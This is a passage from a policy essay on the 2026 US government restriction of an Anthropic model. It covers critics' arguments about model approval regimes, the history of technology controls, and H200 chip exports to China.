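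His employer had used Mythos Preview to repair its browser, so he had reason to value access, but the argument about procedure doesn't depend on that. Someone who thought Fable 5 extremely dangerous should still want the government to write down why, if only so that other developers could avoid the same mistake.

Ball is more worried about what uncertainty does to the industry. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he argued that the supposedly voluntary order of 2 June had created a compulsory approval system, and that nobody, including the administration, knew its requirements. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he added that developers recover much of a model's enormous cost in the first few months, before competitors catch up. Investors in data centres also assume that American companies can sell to the whole world.

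The length of the wait matters because a developer can charge a premium for a new model only until a rival matches it. If that takes four months, a 30-day wait uses up about a quarter of that period, and the 90 days in the May draft would have used up about three-quarters. The loss is smaller if the rival has to wait as well, or if the review runs alongside tests the developer would do anyway.

Ball proposes regulating frontier companies as organisations instead of approving their models one at a time. He also wants lawsuits to establish that making and using a frontier model is protected expression, according to remarks Mowshowitz quotes in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. He accepts that this would limit what the state could require, but thinks some softer regulation would survive. The Free Press reported that Ball announced in mid-June that he was joining OpenAI. The announcement came shortly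 before the government limited the company's new model, but he had been making the same criticism since the spring.

Mowshowitz wants a system of approval but dislikes this one. In May he wrote that prior restraint on the leading laboratories' largest models could be good, and eventually necessary, if it followed formal procedures that were hard to abuse, but he expected the government to do it badly. He argued that opponents had for years treated even preparatory rules as tyranny, so when Mythos arrived, officials had nothing to work from and improvised. He thought the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the obvious body to do the testing, since this government unit had voluntary agreements with five developers and had not noticeably slowed their releases.

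He concedes that even a good approval system slows the spread of useful technology, favours companies with connections and gives foreigners a reason to avoid American models, and that an improvised one does all three to a greater degree. He also grants that earlier proposals may have been premature, but thinks that when a technology improves exponentially, governments can only act too early or too late. That is a fair reason to write the procedure in advance, but it helps less in deciding when to start using it, because anyone proposing an early restriction could make the same argument.

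He is sceptical of Ball's lawsuits because governments already regulate many things that resemble speech as much as a model does. He also expects officials to work around any ruling they find intolerable.

Masnick criticizes the investors, arguing that many of them backed Trump partly on the claim that President Biden would stifle AI, although Biden's executive order never came close to banning a model. When Trump's administration did remove a model, some of these investors defended the decision and others went quiet. In August, Masnick added that the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz had cited its "little tech agenda" to justify supporting Trump, yet smaller companies were left guessing about the secret framework.

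Sacks fits this description well. He defended the June directive, and two months later he warned that Amodei wanted long queues of models waiting for approval. But many people who dislike regulation did object. Neil Chilson had criticised the informal veto in the spring, arguing that such decisions favour insiders and can be worse than formal rules. In August Adam Thierer, co-author of the study of AI technopanic, described the framework as a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Masnick has shown that some investors apply their principles selectively. The principles could still be sound, and whether the directive is right doesn't depend on those investors' opinion of it.

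### Five tests of an approval system

These four writers disagree about whether the government should approve models, but they share many complaints about June. Those complaints suggest five questions to ask about any approval system: whether developers can read the standard beforehand, whether the government has to show evidence, how long a restriction can last, whether someone independent can overturn it, and whether it covers only what the danger requires.

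| Test | Executive order of 2 June | Directive of 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | Fail: the threshold is classified | Fail: no published threshold |
| Evidence | Partial: formal tests, with results shared "as appropriate" | Fail: no public finding, and only a verbal account for Anthropic, by its own report |
| Time limits | Pass: access for up to 30 days | Fail: 18 days, with no end that customers could predict |
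| Right of appeal | Fail, though a developer may decline to take part | Poor: a lawsuit, which could take longer than the restriction |
| Scope | Fair: only models with advanced hacking skills | Fail: two whole models and every foreign national |

The directive's greatest weakness is its scope, which was both too broad and too narrow. It covered Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to repair the flaw, but it would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to check nationality. And if GPT-5.5 could also find everything the flaw exposed, as Anthropic claimed, removing Fable 5 did not remove that ability from the market.

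A system like the one Rasser proposes could do much better. An agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If somebody reported an acute danger later, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency published a written determination within 30 days, and courts could review the result. The remedy would depend on the finding, ranging from a patch and extra monitoring for a narrow jailbreak to restricted access for a dangerous ability with weak safeguards. The June flaw as Anthropic described it would have led to a patch, while the flaw as Sacks described it might have justified an emergency order.

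The obvious difficulty with Rasser's proposal is staffing. It would build on CAISI, which has about 30 employees and has received about $30 million in total since 2024. He answers that an emergency review only has to check one specific claim against tests the agency has already run, and that CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations. This seems reasonable for a reported jailbreak, but less so for a kind of danger nobody has tested for, because 72 hours might not be enough to work out what to look for.

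An approval system could pass all five tests and still be unwise, because officials could publish a foolish standard and apply it fairly. A government could also deny approval to models it considers "woke", a fear that critics raised in May, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A published standard would at least make such denials easier to see and challenge.

The right time limit also depends on how the developer releases the model. If an order against Fable 5 lapses too soon, the government can issue another, and Anthropic can switch the model off again the same evening. A later order can't reverse an open-weight release, so a rule that lets a release go ahead whenever officials miss a deadline is much riskier for open models. The framework reportedly leaves these models out of its review.

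## Who gains and who loses when governments control a technology

In January 2026 the Trump administration made it easier to sell advanced AI chips to China, and in June it barred all foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models. Neither fear of AI nor dislike of regulation explains both decisions. Economists and historians who study why societies restrict technologies usually begin by asking who would lose money or power if a technology spread.

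### Workers, firms and the right to say no

Mokyr (1997) argues in *The Political Economy of Technological Change* that almost any new technique leaves somebody worse off. The losers can do little about it in the market, because declining to buy a product doesn't stop anyone else from buying it. A translator who fears that AI will take her work gains nothing by cancelling her own subscription, so people in her position turn to legislatures, courts and sometimes riots.

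Mokyr, an economic historian who shared a Nobel prize in 2025, thinks people fight over who decides as well as over the technology. He writes the decision as a weighted mix of three procedures, simplified here as

*G* = *aM* + *βD* + (1 − *a* − *β*)*V*.

*M* is the market outcome, *D* is the decision of an authorised group such as a parliament, a court or a panel of experts, and *V* is the result of a popular vote. Each is 1 for adoption and 0 for rejection. The weights can represent the share of cases that each procedure settles.

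Suppose buyers and officials would allow a certain kind of AI and voters would reject it. If the market decides 80% of such cases, officials 15% and voters 5%, the AI goes ahead 95% of the time. If campaigners get half of the market's cases put to a vote instead, that falls to 55%, even though nobody has changed their mind about AI. Restrictionists want to reduce *a*, the market's share, and most of them want officials to take it over.

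This theory predicts that the people and firms that AI undercuts will ask for licences, copyright rules and requirements for sign-off by a qualified human. Professions that already control who may practise should do best. In his 1992 article *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr also identified, alongside the vested interests, intellectuals who have no money at stake but oppose new technology on principle. The Compact writer roughly fits this group.

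Mokyr doesn't think resistance is always harmful. American aircraft makers changed their designs so often after the First World War that they probably delayed a cheap, standard aeroplane. Some resisters want a different version of a technology rather than none. Acemoglu, for example, asks for AI that complements workers.

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey is more sympathetic to the losers. Between 1770 and 1840, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% while average real wages stagnated, according to Frey (2019), in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*. He thinks the Luddites were right to fight back, because they were never going to benefit. Britain hanged some of the Luddites, who had no vote. Frey expects today's displaced workers to be much harder to ignore because they can vote.

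FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democrats, objects in a review of Frey's book *The Technology Trap* that he treats inventions as if they came from nowhere. British manufacturers chose machines that children could operate because children were cheaper than skilled adults and easier to control. If employers can shape a technology to weaken workers, governments may be able to shape it too, so accepting AI or blocking it may not be their only options.

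The displaced-worker theory doesn't fit the timing well, because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast, while economists have found little displacement so far. Calestous Juma, who studied 600 years of such disputes, gave an explanation that fits better in the World Economic Forum's *Why do people resist new technologies?* (2016). He wrote that opposition grows when people expect a small group to get the benefits while the risks spread widely, or when they expect the risks now and the benefits later. Many people see both patterns in AI, whose makers promise cures within a decade while its effect on electricity bills is immediate.

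Juma (2016) also argued in *Innovation and Its Enemies* that economic interests often lie behind stated worries about health, morals or the environment, but he called those worries legitimate. For example, a taxi driver who fears losing income to driverless cars may also be right that they are unsafe.

### Rulers and their rivals

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson pay more attention to people at the top. In *Why Nations Fail* they describe William Lee, a clergyman who invented a knitting machine and asked Elizabeth I for a patent. She refused, and so did James I. According to MIT Better World, Acemoglu explains that both monarchs feared hand knitters would lose their work and rebel. Rulers elsewhere also resisted new technology for centuries, and the FEPS review mentions that Emperor Francis I of Austria blocked new factories in Vienna as late as the early nineteenth century.

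In a 2006 paper, Acemoglu and Robinson argued that rulers obstruct economic change mainly when they are neither completely secure nor facing strong competition. Such rulers could keep power for a long time if nothing changed but might lose it if something did. A completely secure ruler has little to fear from change, and one who faces strong competition would lose office by holding the economy back.

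Rulers can also change their minds about a technology. In Juma's account, Ottoman sultans opposed printing the Koran for nearly 400 years because it would have weakened the religious leaders who interpreted it. They slowly gave way once print seemed to strengthen their rule. A government that reasoned this way about AI would welcome facial recognition cameras and restrict assistants that citizens can run unobserved. That would harm Gladstein's dissident and do nothing to stop the surveillance network that Patel fears.

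Military and trade rivalry also gives states a reason to act. Britain's landed elite might have sided with the craftsmen, but worried that holding back industry would leave the country weaker than its enemies. A government with a serious rival therefore has reason to leave its own industry alone and slow the rival's. For AI, that means free development at home and controls at the border. This theory describes the Trump administration's policy better than the others, though it doesn't determine which goods governments should stop at the border.

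### Earlier controls on technology

| Case | What the controls covered | Who asked for them | Who paid | Did they hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption, 1990s | Exports of software with strong encryption | American intelligence and police agencies | American software companies and their foreign customers | No. The government largely gave up in 2000 |
| Nuclear weapons, from 1968 | Bombs and the means to make their fuel | The nuclear powers, and many states without bombs | States that gave up the option | Mostly |
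| Civil nuclear power in the United States | Building and running reactors | Safety officials, residents and environmental groups | Electricity customers, and people living near coal plants | Yes, perhaps too well |
| Biotechnology, from 1974 | Some gene-splicing experiments, and later some crops | Scientists at first, then consumers | Researchers, then farmers and seed companies | The pause held and then ended. Crop bans vary by country |

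*Encryption.* For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export encryption software only if its keys were short, typically 40 bits, while American customers could buy 128-bit versions. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, took eight days to break a message encrypted with a 40-bit key, using about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. At the same speed, a 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10²⁶ times as long.

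The people whose messages the agencies most wanted to read could get strong encryption anyway, because Phil Zimmermann had released a free program called PGP in 1991 and copies soon spread abroad. Ordinary foreign customers went without. The harm also outlasted the policy. In 2015, security researchers showed that attackers could force many websites to fall back on the old export-grade keys, which programmers had never removed.

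Opponents of AI controls like the precedent of encryption controls best. It fits a published model quite well but fits the training of a new model badly, because one skilled programmer could write strong encryption at home, whereas a frontier model takes a large data centre full of chips from a few manufacturers. Encryption also mainly protects the person who uses it, so its spread helped attackers much less than the spread of a capable hacking model might.

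*Nuclear weapons and nuclear power.* In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons during the 1970s. Nine have them today. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, most countries agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections. In return, the nuclear powers promised to share civilian nuclear technology and to pursue disarmament. They have kept the first promise better than the second. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

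The treaty treated nuclear weapons and nuclear power separately, and their histories then diverged. American regulators did not license the construction of a new reactor between 1978 and 2012. Safety rules were only part of the reason. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected, and construction costs rose. But coal kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power, so caution about reactors probably led to deaths that nobody blamed on the regulator.

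Both halves of this comparison are weak for AI. No company sells nuclear bombs to the public, so a government that renounced them gave up security but very little trade. Companies earn billions from frontier models, and the same model often does both harmless and dangerous work, which makes the treaty's bargain hard to copy. Seismologists can detect a nuclear test in another country, but nobody has a similar instrument for detecting a training run. Nuclear power is a closer comparison for a domestic licensing system, but much of an AI company's work, unlike a reactor, can be moved abroad.

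*Biotechnology.* In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and several colleagues asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with rules that matched each kind of experiment to a level of containment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and began loosening them a few years later, after the feared accidents did not happen.

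Amodei's pacing proposal resembles Asilomar more than a nuclear treaty. Asilomar worked quickly because the field was small, most of its money was public, and nobody had a product to sell. A scientist who broke the rules could lose a grant. AI companies, by contrast, answer to investors and would lose sales every month of a pause.

A sceptic can also say that the scientists were protecting themselves. By writing the rules, they kept legislators from writing stricter ones, and they left biological weapons and most ethical questions off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on some of the work at Harvard and MIT. In Mokyr's terms, experts and elected councillors were disputing who counted as *D*.

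The public later accepted one use of gene-splicing and fought another. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria went on sale in the 1980s with little opposition, because diabetics could see the benefit. Genetically modified crops mostly benefited farmers and seed companies, and shoppers saw only a possible risk. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* lists Russia, Peru, Algeria and Madagascar among countries with strict bans, and says the bans had wide public support. Juma's theory explains this contrast well. It suggests that cheap medical AI would reduce opposition more than another assurance about safety.

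The prohibition on biological weapons has a worse record. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention that banned them and then secretly ran an enormous weapons programme. The convention had no inspectors, and a weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, so rival governments couldn't easily detect the violation. Compliance with a treaty on AI research would be similarly hard to verify.

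### The technologies nobody built

Well-known controls are a poor sample because, as the legal scholar Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), people remember the weapons that states built and forget the ones they abandoned. Few people have heard that Edward Teller drew up plans for a ten-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima, or that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would scatter radioactive dust. They did so even though an attempt at a treaty had failed.

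Maas's list also includes a case from AI. In the early 1990s DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to build thinking machines and moved the money to more practical computing. Historians tend to assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. Maas thinks this leads people to underestimate how often governments and inventors hold back.

In a forum comment, Maas put the number of candidate cases of restraint at about 160 and said that many needed much more analysis. That caution is justified, because engineers who drop a project because it's too heavy to fly aren't showing restraint. Maas attributes the early electric car's decline partly to buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine, but batteries were also poor for most of the following century. Atomic aircraft faced problems of cost as well as fear.

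A list of 160 cases also can't show how common restraint is, because nobody knows how many technologies were candidates for it. Nuclear weapons are one of the few cases with a total to compare against. Maas counts 31 to 38 programmes that governments pursued or considered. Nine states have nuclear weapons now, so roughly three-quarters of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. That is impressive, but many of the governments could rely on an ally's nuclear weapons, and countries that give up frontier AI might not have a similar guarantee.

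According to Maas, past restraint was easier when a technology took many years to pay off and yielded no products to sell in the meantime, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 he thought AI mostly lacked these features. AI still has profitable products and many developers, but public dislike has since emerged, at least in the United States, so the third condition looks closer to being met than it did then.

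### Chips and the meaning of victory

Chips are the only part of AI that governments have tried to control for years. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. Eighteen close allies could buy freely. About 120 other countries, including India, Israel and Switzerland, faced caps on large purchases unless the buyer met security conditions. China and Russia remained shut out. The rule would also have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models.

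Companies do not always get the regulation they want. The AI Now Institute describes Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle as deeply unhappy with this rule. For years technology companies had used talk of an arms race with China to fend off privacy and antitrust laws, and officials were now using it to close markets to American hardware. Nvidia had meanwhile begun to promote "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should build its own systems, which would require each country to buy chips.

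The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, just before most of it took effect. David Sacks said this would help America win the AI race. Biden's officials had defended the rule in almost the same words. Leicht's *Three Fault Lines in Conservative AI Policy* explains that both could be sincere because people mean different things by winning. Some mean military supremacy, and others mean using America's lead to get concessions from other countries, which was the theory behind the rule. Sacks seemed to mean export earnings. Leicht adds a cultural meaning, in which most of the world uses cheap American models.

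Selling Nvidia chips to a data centre in the Gulf can therefore count as a victory for the United States, because it brings in export revenue, or as a defeat, because it gives away leverage that American diplomats might have used in negotiations.

### The H200 in China

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip. The Commerce Department formalised this in January 2026 by agreeing to review such sales case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Sellers could not use production capacity that American customers needed, and shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold in the United States. Buyers had to pass checks, and an outside laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government would also take a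 25% cut.

Financial Express calls the 25% a tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to China, while Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* calls it a cut of revenue. The difference may be partly one of legal form, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but a charge on chips arriving for testing is a tax on imports.

Licensing records that a House committee released in November 2026 show that officials approved sales of nearly 880,000 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD. By May, four companies had permission to buy 272,000 of them, Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent got approval for all 150,000 chips it requested, although the Pentagon had put it on a list of companies linked to China's military in January 2025. Alibaba got approval for 75,000 of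 the roughly 950,000 it wanted, or about 8%, although it was not on the list when officials decided. The list isn't an export ban, but it also doesn't explain which companies got approval.

Three anonymous sources told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of U.S. export controls, had pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). Because the sources weren't named, readers can't judge what they had to gain. In July, Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Both accounts could be true, because by then much of the delay was in Beijing.

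China's government was restricting imports of the same chip. In August it let the first deliveries through to ByteDance and Tencent under its own case-by-case import licences, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. By November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, roughly two-thirds of all the chips in the committee's records. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

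Nvidia then stopped all shipments of these chips and gave no public reason. In the previous quarter, it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. Its board had recently removed Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, and lawmakers were asking whether Nvidia had interfered in a smuggling investigation. The same month, the Commerce Department announced a rule meant to stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips abroad. The rule could also affect the chips that Beijing would not let in.

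### Security or mercantilism?

Mercantilism is the use of trade policy to increase a country's wealth and power at its rivals' expense. It can look much like security policy, since both use licences and are aimed at an enemy. They should differ in whether payment can justify a sale. A government that thinks a chip would help an enemy build weapons shouldn't allow its sale in return for a 25% fee, because the fee doesn't make the chip less dangerous.

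By that standard the H200 policy is largely commercial. The fee, the protection for American buyers and the limit on China's purchases to half of domestic sales all concern who gets the money and the chips. The limit depends on American sales rather than on what the chips would let China train, so if American customers bought twice as many, China could too.

There is a security argument for the sales, though. The H200 is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, which China still can't buy. A government might sell older chips but withhold the best ones, to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware and take customers from Chinese chipmakers. Huang made a similar argument when he said that excluding American companies helped their Chinese competitors. He had an obvious interest in the sales, but Beijing seems to have agreed with him, because it kept most of the H200s out and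 encouraged companies to buy Chinese processors.

Beijing's refusal can be read in the same two ways. It protects Chinese chipmakers from a better product, which is ordinary mercantilism. It also makes China less dependent on a supplier that Washington could cut off at any time, as it did with foreign users of Fable 5. Either motive would lead to the same policy, so an outsider can't tell which one explains it.

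The original controls of 2022 look more like security policy than the sales do, because they took a huge market away from a leading American company, and a mercantilist would normally want to export more. But the controls also weakened the Chinese competition that Anthropic and OpenAI face, so some American firms gained from them.

### China's own restrictions

In July 2026 a column in the Indian newspaper Business Standard relayed reports that China's Ministry of Commerce had called in large technology companies to discuss restricting their best models, possibly by banning exports. Officials reportedly also wanted to limit who could invest in Chinese AI start-ups. They had already told Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, to get approval before taking foreign venture capital, and Meta's $2 billion bid for the Chinese start-up Manus had failed. A few months earlier, legal scholars had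 met to outline a law that could keep frontier systems inside China or withhold them from the public.

These were second-hand reports of discussions, and an export ban on models was still only a possibility. The columnist took them as a sign that Beijing's security fears might be genuine, since cheap open models had been extending China's economic influence and a ban would sacrifice that influence. That is reasonable, but the motive could also be mercantilist. On that account, a country gives its product away to win users while it is behind, then charges for it or keeps it to itself once it is good enough. Blocking a foreign takeover also keeps talent and profits at home, whether or not the software is dangerous.

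A Chinese ban on publishing models would greatly weaken a common American argument against withholding them, which is that Chinese laboratories will publish something similar within months. An American laboratory's decision to withhold a model could stay effective for much longer, and users in poorer countries would lose their main alternative. The two governments could end up enforcing a kind of nonproliferation without agreeing to it, for reasons that have little to do with preventing terrorism.

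### Why both parties split

The Republican coalition contains people who want different things from AI. Hausenloy (2025) divided those around Trump into accelerationists, security hawks and populists. The accelerationists had money and access. Technology companies reported spending $61.5 million on federal lobbying in 2024 and had one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. The hawks agreed that China must not reach superintelligence first, but some wanted to speed America up and others to slow China down.

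These divisions have lasted. Brian Mast, a Republican, led the committee that released the embarrassing chip licences, and the records came from a Republican administration. Mast's side treats a chip sold to Tencent as help for China's army, while Huang and the accelerationists treat it as a sale that would otherwise go to a Chinese company. The two sides can agree about regulation at home and still disagree about chip exports.

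Leicht wrote in 2025 that AI policy was easier for the left, because its support for regulation and its suspicion of big companies led to the same position. He made an exception for moderates who wanted the benefits of technology soon, and that exception has mattered. A Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 after a Democratic legislature passed it, and few House Democrats have co-sponsored the bill to ban superintelligence. Democrats who represent technology companies, or who want growth to pay for public services, have constituents who would lose from a halt. Democrats whose voters worry about jobs and electricity bills are under pressure to support limits.

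A party that opposes regulation can impose export controls fairly easily, because much of the burden falls on foreigners, who don't vote. The president can also act without Congress, and he can exempt one company and later withdraw the exemption, which gives him leverage. A general safety law would bind him too. Trump's officials have kept *a* high for Americans while moving decisions about foreigners to *D*, with themselves as *D*. The June directive went wrong for them partly because they couldn't apply it only to foreigners.

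Populists are much harder for Trump to satisfy. Hausenloy described two overlapping groups: religious traditionalists who think it may be heresy to build a "machine god", and workers who remember what earlier trade deals and automation did to factory towns. The broadcaster Tucker Carlson spoke for the first group when he said of AI that "if it's bad for people we should strangle it in its crib". As for the workers, Frey and two colleagues found that Trump's biggest gains over Mitt Romney's 2012 result came in places that had adopted the most industrial robots. Voters there should be the ones to resist under the displaced-worker theory, but they helped elect a president who refuses to slow AI down.

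Part of the explanation may be that AI has not affected them yet. Hausenloy expected it to reach films, finance and programming before manual work, so its first victims would be people many populists have little sympathy for. Rivalry with China also helps hold the coalition together, since Bannon wants to keep chips from Beijing as much as any hawk does. Trump can't run for president again, so he has less reason to fear these voters than his successors do.

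In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance tried to please everyone by promising deregulation, the defeat of America's adversaries and a say for workers. Leicht thought that if AI began to replace large numbers of people, a backlash would follow by default, because protecting jobs wins more votes than technology strategy. He also expected some candidates for 2028 to accept the job losses to keep the technology industry's support. Republican primary voters, including those in Frey's robot counties, would then have to choose between those candidates and their rivals.
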